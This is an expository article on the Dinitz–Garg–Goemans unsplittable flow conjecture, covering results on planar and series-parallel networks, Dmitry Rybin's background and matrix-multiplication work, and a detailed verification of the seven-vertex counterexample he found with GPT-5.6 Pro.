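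Morell and Skutella did not think that the techniques of the 1999 paper could give lower bounds, and they constructed networks on which the algorithm in that paper lets a load fall arbitrarily far. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues, including Skutella, later pointed out that pushing flow around the same cycles in the reverse direction protects the lower limits, just as the original direction protects the upper limits.

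When the demands divide one another, an unsplittable flow can meet both limits and the cost guarantee. Morell and Skutella showed that every fractional flow is then a weighted average of unsplittable flows whose loads all lie within D of the fractional loads. They follow the stages of Skutella's algorithm, but at each stage they write the current flow as a weighted average of flows with rounded loads instead of choosing the cheapest one. Rounding down changes a load by no more than rounding up does, so the same sum of differences bounds the error in both directions.

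For arbitrary demands, they proved a weaker result without costs. There is an unsplittable flow whose load on every arc is at least half the fractional load minus D, and at most twice the fractional load plus D.

### Two further conjectures

Morell and Skutella conjectured that the factors of one half and two are unnecessary. In their two-sided conjecture, every fractional flow on an acyclic network has an unsplittable flow with

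x(a) − D ≤ y(a) ≤ x(a) + D on every arc a.

The network has to be acyclic because of the lower limits. If a fractional flow sends 100 D round a cycle and there is only one shipment, no single path can put more than D on any arc of the cycle. For Goemans's conjecture one can cancel the circulating flow, but here cancelling it would violate the lower limits.

Part of the motivation came from a scheduling problem that Lars Rohwedder pointed out to them in February 2020. Jobs arrive at different times, and each can run only on certain machines. The aim is to minimise the longest time between any job's arrival and its completion. Rohwedder's network has a chain of arcs for each machine, with one vertex per job in order of arrival. Each job's terminal is attached to that job's vertex on the chain of every machine that can run it. The load at any point on a chain is the total work of the jobs that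 branch off after it.

The work that arrives for a machine during an interval is therefore the difference between two loads on its chain. If the first load is at most D too high and the second at most D too low, the difference is at most 2D too large. An upper limit alone would not help, since the second load could then be too low by any amount. D is the length of the longest job, which is at most the optimal waiting-and-running time. An efficient method for finding the two-sided flow would therefore give schedules within a factor of 3 of the optimum. The best factor known at the time, due to Bansal and Kulkarni, grows with the logarithm of the number of jobs.

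Morell and Skutella's stronger conjecture adds Goemans's cost condition to the two-sided limits. Equivalently, the conjecture is that every fractional flow on an acyclic network is a weighted average of unsplittable flows that stay within D of it in both directions. In 2022, Morell and Skutella proved this only for demands that divide one another. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues later proved it for series-parallel networks. The stronger conjecture implies Goemans's, so a counterexample to Goemans's conjecture also refutes the stronger one, but does not by itself refute the two-sided conjecture without costs.

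## 2023 to July 2026: planar networks and a doubled allowance

Skutella's results from the early 2000s, and their 2022 extension, restrict the demands. In 2023 Traub and colleagues instead restricted the network to be acyclic and planar, and allowed any demands. Until then, they wrote, there were "arguably no non-trivial graph classes" for which anyone had proved Goemans's conjecture.

They proved two theorems about a fractional flow x on such a network. The first, which does not involve costs, confirms Morell and Skutella's two-sided conjecture for planar networks. It shows that some unsplittable flow always stays within D of x, above and below, on every arc. The second shows that, for any arc costs, some unsplittable flow costs no more than x and stays within double that allowance, 2D. An arc with a fractional load of 10D would then carry at most 12D, compared with about 15.8D under Skutella's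 bounds for general networks.

Traub and colleagues also showed that in networks with cycles, it is hard even to approximately meet required minimum loads. For k terminals with demand 1 and any number λ below k, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some unsplittable flow meets every minimum from networks where every unsplittable flow falls short of at least one minimum by more than λ. This is hard because a path may have to cross a particular arc without visiting any vertex twice. The parts of the path before and after that arc must then share no vertices, and deciding whether two such parts exist is NP-hard when the network has cycles.

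### Turning the network into a list

A network drawn in the plane can be replaced with a numbered list of paths. At each vertex between the source and the terminals, the procedure joins an incoming arc to an outgoing arc that is its next neighbour counterclockwise. It joins them for as much flow as both carry, removes any arc with no flow left, and repeats. Each join connects neighbours, so no later join can cross it. Following the joins from the source divides the flow into paths that may touch or run side by side but never cross. Traub and colleagues number these paths counterclockwise around the source.

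The paths of two terminals never alternate in this list. Two paths to terminal A form a closed curve through the source. Terminal B lies on one side of the curve, and its paths cannot cross the curve, so they all leave the source on that side. The order A, B, A, B is therefore impossible, but A, B, B, A and A, A, B, B can both occur.

The paths that share an arc are almost consecutive around the source. Traub and colleagues prove that they can always be made consecutive by adding or removing all the paths to certain terminals. In one of the paper's examples, only paths 1 and 4 out of six use a certain arc. Adding paths 5 and 6, the only two that lead to one of the terminals, gives the unbroken run 4, 5, 6, 1. This does not affect the rounding error, because the fractional and unsplittable flows send the same total along that terminal's paths, equal to its demand.

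It is therefore enough to choose one path per terminal so that the chosen demands differ from the fractional loads by at most D on every unbroken run. The same bound then holds on every arc.

### Keeping a running difference

The algorithm chooses paths in a single pass through the list. It tracks the fractional load so far minus the demand chosen so far, and keeps this difference between −D/2 and D/2. It chooses a path unless doing so would push the difference below −D/2. Once it has chosen a path for a terminal, it skips that terminal's remaining paths. If it reaches a terminal's last path without having chosen any of the earlier ones, it must choose the last.

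Suppose terminals A, B and C have demands 4, 3 and 4. Then D = 4, and the difference must stay between −2 and 2.

| Path | Terminal | Fractional load | Decision | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | choose | −1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | skip, since choosing would give −3 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 2 | choose, since it is B's last path | −1 |
| 4 | A | 1 | skip, since A has a path | 0 |
| 5 | C | 2 | choose | −2 |
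| 6 | C | 2 | skip, since C has a path | 0 |

Forced decisions are safe because the terminals' paths do not alternate. Each terminal has either all or none of its paths between two paths of another terminal, so its contribution cancels. When B has to take path 3, the difference returns to −1, its value before B's first path.

The error on a run of paths is the change in the running difference from the start of the run to its end. Both values lie between −D/2 and D/2, so the error is at most D. The errors on the whole list sum to zero, so a run that wraps past the end of the list has the same error as the paths it leaves out, with the opposite sign.

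### Why costs double the allowance

Costs are easy to handle when every terminal has exactly two paths and sends half its demand along each. Switching every terminal to the path the algorithm did not choose gives a second routing with equal and opposite errors, so both routings stay within the same limits. The two routings average to the fractional flow, so at least one of them costs no more than that flow. For such flows, the argument proves Goemans's conjecture with the allowance D.

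Other flows need several rounds of halving. The method first adjusts the shares slightly, without raising the cost, so that each is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ for some large k. For each terminal, it pairs the paths whose share is an odd multiple of 1/2ᵏ. One path in each pair gains 1/2ᵏ and the other loses it, and choosing which gains is again a problem with two equal halves. All shares are then multiples of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, and the next round begins. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 might become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and then 1, 0 and 0.

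No round raises the cost, but the errors add up. The last round can change the running difference by D/2, the one before it by D/4, and so on. These changes total at most D, compared with a limit of D/2 without costs. A run of paths can therefore be off by up to 2D.

Traub and colleagues considered two ways to bring the allowance back to D and found a small example that rules out each. The first was to keep the running difference within D/2 even with costs. Suppose a single terminal with demand 1 has two paths. The first in the list is free and carries 0.01, and the second has cost 1 and carries 0.99. The fractional flow costs 0.99, so only the free path is cheap enough. Choosing it makes the running difference −0.99, which is outside the D/2 bound of 0.5.

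The other way would be to improve the bound for the case of equal halves, so that every run is off by at most D/2 and the later doubling gives D. The obstacle is a list of six paths to terminals A, B, C, C, B, A, with demands of 2 for A and C and 1 for B. Whichever path is chosen for each terminal, some run is off by at least 1.5, which exceeds D/2 = 1.

An allowance below D is enough in both examples, so they rule out methods of proof without disproving the conjecture. For planar networks, it remained open whether an allowance from D up to 2D would be enough. Rybin's network is planar and shows that D is too small.

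### Networks on other surfaces

The journal version, *Single-source unsplittable flows in planar and bounded-genus graphs*, appeared in *Mathematical Programming* in 2026. Ramos and colleagues cite it in their Isabelle entry, dated 22 July 2026, the day Rybin announced the counterexample.

The genus of a network is the smallest number of handles on any surface where one can draw the network without crossings. Planar networks have genus 0, and networks that fit on the surface of a doughnut but not in the plane have genus 1.

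On a doughnut, a closed curve need not divide the surface in two. Two paths to terminal A can form a loop around the hole while two paths to terminal B form a loop through it. The loops meet only at the source, where the paths leave in the order A, B, A, B without crossing. The planar argument fails here because B's contribution may not have cancelled by the time A is forced to take its last path.

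### Series-parallel networks

In December 2024 Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved the conjecture, with its allowance of D, for series-parallel networks, a narrower class of planar networks. A series-parallel network has a start vertex and an end vertex, and is built from single arcs using two operations that Ge and colleagues define. Combining two networks in series merges the end of one with the start of the other, and combining them in parallel merges their starts and merges their ends.

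For example, connecting the arcs a→c and c→b in series, and the result in parallel with an arc a→b, gives two routes from a to b. Adding s→a in series before them and b→t after them, then an arc s→t in parallel with the whole, gives a network with six arcs and three routes from s to t.

The four-vertex network from the 1999 paper, with arcs s→u, s→v, u→v, u→w and v→w, is planar but not series-parallel. It has one route from s to w through u and another through v, and the arc u→v joins them. Series and parallel composition cannot create such a link between two parallel routes.

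For series-parallel networks, Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved Morell and Skutella's stronger conjecture, which adds the cost condition to the two-sided limits. Their theorem also allows many sources, with each shipment travelling between its own pair of vertices. Debgupta, Morell and Skutella point out in *Unsplittable Transshipments* (2026) that with many sources, even the 1999 theorem fails on general networks.

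In *Pinning on Tight Cuts*, Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg count the series-parallel algorithm among several that use a technique called pinning. Pinning a shipment from s to t at a vertex m means replacing it with two shipments of the same size, one from s to m and one from m to t. Joining their routes at the end gives a single path. Pinning forces the shipment through m, which can make even a fractional flow impossible, so an algorithm has to choose its pins carefully. Where two networks meet in series, pinning at the vertex they share rules out no paths, since every path from one network to the other already passes through it.

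The fixed direction of the arcs also matters. Skutella had shown that an excess of 1.1 D can be unavoidable on a ring of two-way links, where each shipment goes clockwise or anticlockwise. Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg studied outerplanar networks of two-way links, which can be drawn without crossings and with every vertex on the outer boundary. They found cases where the excess must come arbitrarily close to 4/3 D, and proved that 2D is always enough. Their result does not imply the series-parallel theorem, which does not apply to these networks.

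### Getting a cost guarantee from a method that ignores cost

In October 2025 Swamy and colleagues connected the two-sided conjecture without costs to Goemans's conjecture. They proved that if the two-sided conjecture is true, every acyclic network has an unsplittable flow that costs no more than the fractional flow x and stays within 2D of it on every arc. They used a technique that Swamy and Linhares had developed for a spanning tree problem, and gave a shorter proof of that technique.

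Assume there is a method that rounds any fractional flow to within D on every arc but ignores costs. The reduction uses it once.

1. Among all fractional flows that stay within D of x on every arc, find a cheapest one, x′. This is a linear program. Since x itself qualifies, x′ costs no more than x.
2. Delete every arc on which x′ carries nothing.
3. Apply the rounding method to x′. The result is an unsplittable flow y within D of x′ on every arc.

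On every arc, y is within D of x′ and x′ is within D of x, so y is within 2D of x. The rounding method may produce a y that costs more than x′, but never one that costs more than x.

To see why, change x′ slightly by adding a small multiple δ of the difference x − y. The new flow still meets the demands, because x and y deliver the same amounts. Its loads are nonnegative when δ is small enough, because step 2 ensures that y uses only arcs on which x′ has a positive load. It also stays within D of x, because

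x′ + δ(x − y) − x = (1 − δ)(x′ − x) + δ(x′ − y).

On each arc, x′ − x and x′ − y both lie between −D and D, so their weighted average does too. The new flow was therefore one of the candidates in step 1 and cannot cost less than x′. Since adding δ(x − y) did not lower the cost, x costs at least as much as y.

For example, three shipments of 4 units each can use two parallel arcs, A, which is free, and B, which costs 1 per unit. The fractional flow x puts 3 units on A and 9 on B, so it costs 9. If the cost-free method rounds x directly, it may put all 12 units on B. Both loads stay within D = 4 of x, but the cost rises to 12. The reduction first moves 4 units, the most it can, from B to A. The resulting flow x′ has 7 units on A and 5 on B, and costs 5. Rounding x′ to within 4 puts either 4 units on A and 8 on B, at a cost of 8, or 8 on A and 4 on B, at a cost of 4. Both cost less than the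 original 9.

This argument needs the lower limits in the two-sided conjecture. The 1999 theorem ensures only that y is less than x′ + D. If the averaging step relied on that guarantee alone, step 1 would have to let x′ exceed x by any amount, and nothing would then limit the final load.

A smaller allowance is also possible at a higher cost. If step 1 allows a deviation of only θD, with θ between 0 and 1, the final loads stay within (1 + θ)D of x and the cost is at most 1/θ times that of x. With θ = 1/2, the allowance is 1.5D and the cost at most doubles. As the allowance approaches D, the bound on the cost grows without limit.

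When a theorem that ignores costs has been proved, the reduction gives a result with costs that does not depend on a conjecture. Applied to the planar theorem, it gives the allowance of 2D with costs after a single rounding, instead of the long series of halvings. For rings of two-way links, Däubel had shown that an excess of 1.3D is enough when costs are ignored. Swamy and colleagues deduced that 2.6D is enough when the cost may not rise.

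### What specialists expected

For general networks, nobody had proved that some fixed multiple of D was enough to keep the cost from rising. Swamy and colleagues wrote that this weaker form of Goemans's conjecture was also "wide open", and that proving it would be a breakthrough. Their reduction made the two-sided conjecture look harder to prove, because a proof would also settle the weaker form. They called the two-sided conjecture the more ambitious statement to prove, and added "if true" in brackets. By the same reduction, an acyclic network on which every unsplittable flow within 2D of x costs more than x would refute the two-sided conjecture.

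In 2026 Debgupta and colleagues extended the 1999 theorem to networks with several sources, each with a fixed supply. A terminal may receive flow from more than one source, but along only one path from each. The excess on every arc again stays below D, which is now the largest demand or supply. They wrote that the two-sided question was still open even for a single source, and conjectured that the answer is yes for several sources too. They mentioned Goemans's conjecture only as the "famous" motivation for work on costs.

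These papers treated Goemans's conjecture as a statement to prove. Swamy and colleagues reported no search for counterexamples and gave no reason to doubt the conjecture beyond the lack of progress. The series-parallel theorem did imply that any counterexample had to contain a bridge like the arc u→v, or some other feature that series-parallel networks lack.

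## Dmitry Rybin's training and work before July 2026

Rybin trained in pure mathematics and then moved to machine learning, where he built programs that search for faster algorithms. He was not one of the few specialists in unsplittable flow, and none of the papers listed on his website is about it, but he had known about Goemans's conjecture since 2020.

### From Nizhny Tagil to Shenzhen

On his website, Rybin writes that he was born in Nizhny Tagil, a manufacturing city in Russia, and first heard of the national mathematics olympiad at 16. In April 2016 he placed in its top six, according to his biography, or top five, according to his list of awards. That June he attended the training camp for Russia's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

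Rybin spent his last school years at a lyceum of the Ural Federal University, according to HSE University's interview with him after the disproof, *AI Enables Researchers to Tackle More Complex and Important Problems*. He scored the maximum 300 points across three national school-leaving exams and chose HSE's mathematics faculty on friends' advice.

Rybin studied there from 2017 to 2021 and graduated with highest honours. He did research in homological algebra, representation theory, combinatorics and mathematical physics under Boris Feigin and Valery Gritsenko. In 2019 he won a Grand First Prize, the highest award category, at the International Mathematics Competition for university students.

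In 2021 he moved to Shenzhen for a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, supervised by Zhi-Quan (Tom) Luo. There he contributed to a project to optimise the design of South Korea's 5G network. He received the doctorate about a month before the HSE University interview. His dissertation is on search methods based on machine learning for combinatorial optimisation, which means finding the best of a finite but usually enormous number of possible solutions.

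Press reports call Rybin an AI researcher, which fits his dissertation, and the co-founder of a start-up. Nikitas (2026) names the company as Autokernel in HuffPost Greece's *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*. In the interview, Rybin said he and some Chinese friends were building "a $100 million start-up" in Shenzhen to discover new algorithms with AI. He did not name the start-up or say whether the $100 million was a valuation, money raised or a target.

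### Multiplying a matrix by its transpose

Rybin's best-known earlier result is RXTX, an algorithm that speeds up a common calculation, the product of a matrix and its transpose. Rybin, Zhang and Luo published it in May 2025 in *XXt Can Be Faster*.

A matrix X is a rectangular table of numbers, and its transpose, written Xᵗ, has the rows of X as its columns. To find each entry of the product XXᵗ, one takes two rows of X, multiplies their first entries, their second entries and so on, and adds the results. If X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then XXᵗ has rows (5, 11) and (11, 25). The 11 appears twice because the order in which rows 1 and 2 are combined doesn't matter. Statisticians use such products to measure how pairs of variables vary together, and the standard formula for linear regression contains one.

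Because of this symmetry, computing XXᵗ directly takes about half the work of a general matrix product. For 4×4 matrices, it takes 40 multiplications instead of 64.

Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that general matrix products can also be computed faster. His method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. The entries may themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can be repeated inside each block. Doubling the size of the matrices then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight. Multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so researchers in this field mainly count multiplications.

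The best earlier method for real matrices, which Arrigoni and colleagues published in 2021, uses Strassen's algorithm and the symmetry of the product. It divides X into four blocks, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. The product XXᵗ has AAᵗ + BBᵗ and CCᵗ + DDᵗ on its diagonal and ACᵗ + BDᵗ in one corner. Cook (2025) explains in *Multiplying a matrix by its transpose* that the opposite corner needs no calculation and that the diagonal blocks are sums of smaller products of the same kind. The method therefore makes four recursive calls, one on each block, and computes two general products, ACᵗ and BDᵗ.

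Let M(n) be the number of multiplications that Strassen's method needs for a general product of n×n matrices, and S(n) the number that the 2021 method needs for XXᵗ. Then

S(n) = 4S(n/2) + 2M(n/2).

For large n, S(n) is close to a fixed share γ of M(n). Since M(n) = 7M(n/2), the equation becomes 7γ = 4γ + 2, so γ = 2/3.

RXTX divides X into a four-by-four grid of blocks and uses 8 recursive calls and 26 general products. Strassen's method needs 49 block products for the same grid, so the share α satisfies 49α = 8α + 26. This gives α = 26/41, or about 0.634, 5% below 2/3.

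The eight recursive calls multiply each block in the top and bottom rows of X by its own transpose. Adding the results in two groups of four gives two corner blocks of the answer. Because the answer is symmetric, only eight other blocks need to be found, and each is a sum or difference of some of the 26 general products. Most of the saving comes from reusing products. For example, the product of one block of X and the transpose of the sum of two others contributes to six of the eight remaining blocks.

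On a 4×4 matrix of ordinary numbers, RXTX uses 34 multiplications and the 2021 method uses 38, a saving of about 10% that shrinks towards 5% as the matrix grows. This may explain why the saving for XXᵗ is given as 10% on Rybin's website and 5% in the paper.

### Additions and running time

A scheme with fewer multiplications can still be slower if it needs many more additions. RXTX originally used 139 block additions. Rybin and colleagues reduced the number to 100 by running a second search for sums that occur more than once, such as the sum of the sixth and seventh blocks.

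RXTX uses fewer total additions and multiplications than the 2021 method for matrices of size 256 and above. At size 256, their formulas give about 21.7 million operations for RXTX and 21.9 million for the older method, a difference of just over 1%. For very large matrices, the difference again approaches 5%.

They also timed the algorithm on a laptop processor, using 1,000 random matrices of size 6144. RXTX divided each matrix into blocks once and used BLAS, a standard library for matrix calculations, to compute the 34 block products. It took 2.524 seconds on average, compared with 2.778 seconds for BLAS's own routine for XXᵗ, and was faster in 99% of the runs.

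That is a gain of 9%, but the test did not include the 2021 method. With a single division into blocks, RXTX uses only about 6% fewer multiplications than the direct calculation, and it needs extra additions. So part of the gain probably comes from the library, which may run general products more efficiently than symmetric ones.

### How the search found the scheme

The search looked for a short list of products from which every entry of XXᵗ can be put together by addition and subtraction. Rybin and colleagues illustrate it with a 2×2 matrix whose rows are (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). There are three target expressions:

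- x₁² + x₂²
- x₃² + x₄²
- x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

A candidate product multiplies one combination of the four entries by another, with each entry added, subtracted or left out. For instance, the third target is the sum of the candidates x₁·x₃ and x₂·x₄. It also equals (x₁ + x₂)·(x₃ + x₄) − x₁·x₄ − x₂·x₃. The second way uses three products instead of two, but it can still be better if other targets need the same products.

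For a 4×4 matrix, each combination involves 16 entries, so there are about 43 million possibilities for each factor and nearly 2 quadrillion pairs. No program can consider all subsets of these pairs, so the search uses a sample.

1. A model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own attempts, proposes thousands of candidate products.
2. An integer program, which is a linear program with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers, finds tens of thousands of ways to write the targets in terms of the candidates.
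3. A second integer program picks the smallest set of candidates that is enough for every target.

The process then repeats as a large neighbourhood search, which keeps part of the current solution and looks for a better replacement for the rest. Integer programs can be very slow to solve, but Rybin and colleagues report that commercial software solves both of these quickly.

They describe the method as a simplification of AlphaTensor, the Google DeepMind system that found new matrix multiplication schemes in 2022. AlphaTensor chose the two factors of each product and where in the answer to use it. In Rybin's method, the learned model chooses only the factors, and exact optimisation determines where to use the products.

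The second integer program finds the smallest set among the sampled candidates. A shorter scheme could still exist that uses products outside the sample, so the search does not prove that 34 is the minimum. Checking that the scheme is correct is much easier, and only requires expanding the 34 products and comparing the results with XXᵗ.

### Other methods for the same product

For some kinds of number, a better method than RXTX already existed. In *On Fast Multiplication of a Matrix by its Transpose*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2020) gave a scheme for 2×2 blocks that uses three recursive calls and two general products. Combined with Strassen's method, it gives 7γ = 3γ + 2, so γ = 1/2. The scheme works over the complex numbers and in systems such as arithmetic modulo a prime, but not over the real numbers, which most applications in statistics use.

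For real matrices, RXTX held the record for at most six months. In November, *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta, 2025) lowered the share to 22/37 (about 0.595) from 8/13 (about 0.615), which was already better than RXTX. The new scheme also uses 34 products for a 4×4 matrix, but more of them are recursive calls, which take less computation than general products. If q of the 34 are recursive calls, the share is (34 − q)/(49 − q). This gives 26/41 for RXTX, where q = 8, and 22/37 for the new scheme, where q = 12.

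| Method | Blocks | Recursive calls | General products | Share of a general product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrigoni and colleagues | 2×2 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Rybin and colleagues | 4×4 | 8 | 26 | 0.634 |
| Khoruzhii and colleagues | 4×4 | 12 | 22 | 0.595 |
| Dumas and colleagues (not for real numbers) | 2×2 | 3 | 2 | 0.500 |

Khoruzhii and colleagues used a random search rather than a learned model. Their program moves from one correct scheme to another by changing two products that share a factor. Occasionally two products merge into one, which shortens the scheme.

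All of these methods improve only the constant factor. For any two square matrices A and B of the same size, if X is A stacked on top of Bᵗ, then one block of XXᵗ is the product AB. A method that sped up XXᵗ by more than a constant factor would therefore do the same for general matrix multiplication.

### Other papers, and one withdrawal

In October 2025, Rybin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to language models in *Exact Causal Attention with 10% Fewer Operations*. In causal attention, a model compares each word of a text with the words before it but not with later ones. The comparisons therefore form triangular matrices, which have zeros on one side of the diagonal, and the paper presented a faster way to multiply such matrices. It reported speed-ups on graphics processors over the default routines of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Rybin withdrew the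 paper six days after posting it. A January 2026 copy of his website still mentioned the 10% saving but did not list the paper.

His first preprint, a 2021 paper in pure mathematics, studies a family of polytopes that arise in the representation theory of Lie algebras. A 2022 paper, listed in the csauthors.net bibliography *Dmitry Rybin* but not on his own site, gives a fast algorithm for directing radio signals with a reflecting surface. In 2023 he worked on neural networks for graphs with several types of node.

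He published two papers in 2024. One, with Zhiwei Tang and Tsung-Hui Chang, is about optimisation when the only feedback is a person's ranking of the options. The other, which he wrote alone for the journal *Discrete Optimization*, is about when a greedy algorithm finds the best overall solution by making the best immediate choice at every step.

Rybin had previously used GPT-5 to prove a theorem about matrix multiplication, according to a blog post listed on his website.

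### Earlier attempts on the flow conjecture

Rybin told HSE University that he first came across Goemans's conjecture in 2020, as a fourth-year mathematics student, and "immediately wanted either to prove it or disprove it". He worked on it from time to time over the following years, at first alone and later also with two earlier OpenAI models, o1 (first released in September 2024) and o3.

His attempts took many weeks in all, by his own account in HuffPost Greece. The interview shows that he had already tried using a model before July 2026, though the article suggests otherwise by placing those weeks before his decision to use ChatGPT.

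Rybin mentioned only his own work and the two models, not the kind of search program that had produced RXTX. Such a program might have suited the problem, since a counterexample, like RXTX, is much easier to check than to find. But the search for RXTX began with a fixed list of targets, while in the search for a counterexample even the network was unknown.

In the same interview, Rybin said his strength was concentrating intensely on one problem for a short time, which had helped him in competitions. He said the hardest part of the doctorate was getting used to how long research takes. In July 2026, within weeks of completing the degree, he returned to the conjecture and this time gave it to GPT-5.6 Pro.

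## 22 July 2026: the seven-vertex counterexample and its verification

Rybin announced the disproof in a post on X, and Zucker reprinted its text the next day in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*. The text consists of four sentences and a link to the chat in which GPT-5.6 Pro found the counterexample. It begins "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture is false" and refers to a picture of a network. Rybin wrote that on this network a fractional flow costs 58, while any unsplittable flow that exceeds the capacities by at most 15 costs at least 60.

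Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found it. Rybin acknowledged in a follow-up that counterexamples to old conjectures were "becoming a meme", but added that he had really cared about the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and thought almost every expert on graph flows had considered it. The user skybrian quotes these remarks in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes.

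By coincidence, the journal version of Traub and colleagues' planar paper went online the same day. Ramos and colleagues describe it as still treating the cost question as open.

### Drawing the network

The network can be drawn with the source s and three junctions u, v and w in a row from left to right, joined by the arcs s→u, u→v and v→w. These three arcs form the backbone. Terminal t1 is above the row, t3 is below it, and t2 is below t3. The arcs v→t1, w→t2 and w→t3 connect the backbone to the terminals. The six arcs described so far have zero cost.

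The other three arcs are shortcuts that bypass part of the backbone. They run from s to t1 at a cost of 2 per unit, from s to t2 at 3 per unit, and from u to t3 at 2 per unit. No two of the nine arcs cross in this layout, so the network is planar.

Terminals t1 and t3 have demands of 15, and t2 has a demand of 10. The largest demand D is therefore 15. Each terminal has a paid path, which uses its shortcut, and a free path, which follows the backbone:

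| Terminal | Demand | Paid path | Free path | Fractional flow on paid path | Fractional flow on free path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 15 | s→t1 | s→u→v→t1 | 10 | 5 |
| t2 | 10 | s→t2 | s→u→v→w→t2 | 6 | 4 |
| t3 | 15 | s→u→t3 | s→u→v→w→t3 | 10 | 5 |

Tracing each path backwards from its terminal shows that there are no other paths. Exactly two arcs enter each terminal, its shortcut and an arc from v or w. The only arc into w comes from v, the only arc into v comes from u, and the only arc into u comes from s. So the last arc of a path determines the rest of it.

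This also rules out hybrid paths, unintended routes that join pieces of two intended ones at a shared vertex, because the shortcuts lead straight into terminals and no arc leaves a terminal.

### The fractional flow

The fractional flow sends two thirds of the shipments for t1 and t3, and three fifths of the shipment for t2, along their paid paths. Adding up the flow on each arc gives the nine loads. The last column shows each load plus the allowance of 15.

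| Arc | Cost per unit | Flow for t1 | Flow for t2 | Flow for t3 | Fractional load | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→t1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| s→t2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| u→t3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| s→u | 0 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| u→v | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 29 |
| v→w | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 24 |
| v→t1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| w→t2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| w→t3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

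Only the first three arcs cost anything, so the cost of the flow is

2 × 10 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 10 = 58.

In his post, Rybin measures overload against capacities, while the conjecture uses fractional loads. The two are the same in this network because each arc's capacity equals its fractional load. The fractional flow is the only one that fits within these capacities, so it is also the cheapest such flow. The two arcs into t1 can carry 10 + 5 = 15 units in total, exactly the demand of t1, so both must be full. The same is true at t2 and t3, and these loads determine those on the backbone.

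### All eight unsplittable routings

Sending a whole shipment to any terminal along its paid path costs 30 (2 × 15 for t1, 3 × 10 for t2 and 2 × 15 for t3), so an unsplittable flow costs 30 times the number of terminals that use their paid paths.

Only the three backbone arcs need to be compared with the limits. Each of the other six arcs serves a single terminal, so its load is at most that terminal's demand. That demand is at most D, so the load cannot exceed the arc's fractional load by more than D.

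| Path for t1 | Path for t2 | Path for t3 | Load on s→u (limit 39) | Load on u→v (limit 29) | Load on v→w (limit 24) | Cost | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | paid | paid | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | yes |
| free | paid | paid | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | yes |
| paid | free | paid | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| paid | paid | free | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | yes |
| free | free | paid | 40 | 25 | 10 | 30 | no, s→u |
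| free | paid | free | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 | no, u→v |
| paid | free | free | 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 | no, v→w |
| free | free | free | 40 | 40 | 25 | 0 | no, all three |

Four of the eight routings are admissible. One costs 90 and the other three cost 60. No admissible routing costs 58 or less, so Goemans's cost conjecture is false.

The gap of 2 is only about 3.4% of the fractional cost, but the conjecture allowed no increase. Admissible routings exist on this network, as the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem guarantees. Depending on which cycles it picks, the 1999 algorithm can end with all three shipments on paid paths, at a cost of 90, or with only the shipment for t3 on its free path, at a cost of 60.

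No two terminals can both take their free paths without overloading some arc. Each pair conflicts on a different part of the backbone.

The shipment for t3 crosses s→u on either of its paths, so this arc always carries at least 15 units. If the shipments for t1 and t2 both take their free paths, they add 15 and 10 units, bringing the total to 40, one more than the limit. This conflict is the least obvious of the three because it doesn't depend on which path the shipment for t3 takes.

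All three free paths cross u→v. The shipments for t1 and t3 together put 30 units on it, again one above the limit. The smaller shipment for t2 fits on this arc with either of them, for a total of 25. It conflicts with t1 on s→u and with t3 on v→w, where the two shipments total 25 against a limit of 24.

### Why splitting escapes the conflicts

A conflict concerns two whole shipments. The fractional flow never puts a whole shipment on a free path. It puts a third of the shipment for t1 there, two fifths of the one for t2, and a third of the one for t3. In units of whole shipments, this comes to

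1/3 + 2/5 + 1/3 = 16/15,

or slightly more than one shipment.

An admissible routing cannot split shipments, and the conflicts prevent it from sending more than one of the three on its free path. If no shipment uses its free path, the total cost is 90, and each shipment moved to its free path saves 30. The fractional flow saves 16/15 of that amount, or 32, and so costs 58, while an admissible routing saves at most 30 and so costs at least 60.

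The same count shows that the fractional flow is not a weighted average of admissible routings, so it lies outside their polytope, as a counterexample requires. Each admissible routing has at most one shipment on a free path, so any average of them does too, but the fractional flow has 16/15. The prices of 2, 3 and 2 were chosen so that every whole shipment costs the same on its paid path, which means the total cost depends only on how many shipments take paid paths.

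The numbers have to be balanced because the flow on the free paths affects both the cost and the limits. If the planner sends 5 units to t2 for free instead of 4 and changes nothing else, the fractional load on each backbone arc rises by 1 and the limits become 40, 30 and 25. These equal the loads that the three conflicting pairs produce, so the conflicts disappear and a routing with two free shipments is admissible at a cost of 30. If the planner sends only 3 units to t2 for free, the conflicts remain, but the fractional flow costs 61, so a routing that costs 60 is cheap enough.

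Any amount strictly between 3⅓ and 5 works if everything else stays fixed. Ge and colleagues later found the exact conditions for the case where all the demands and flows can vary.

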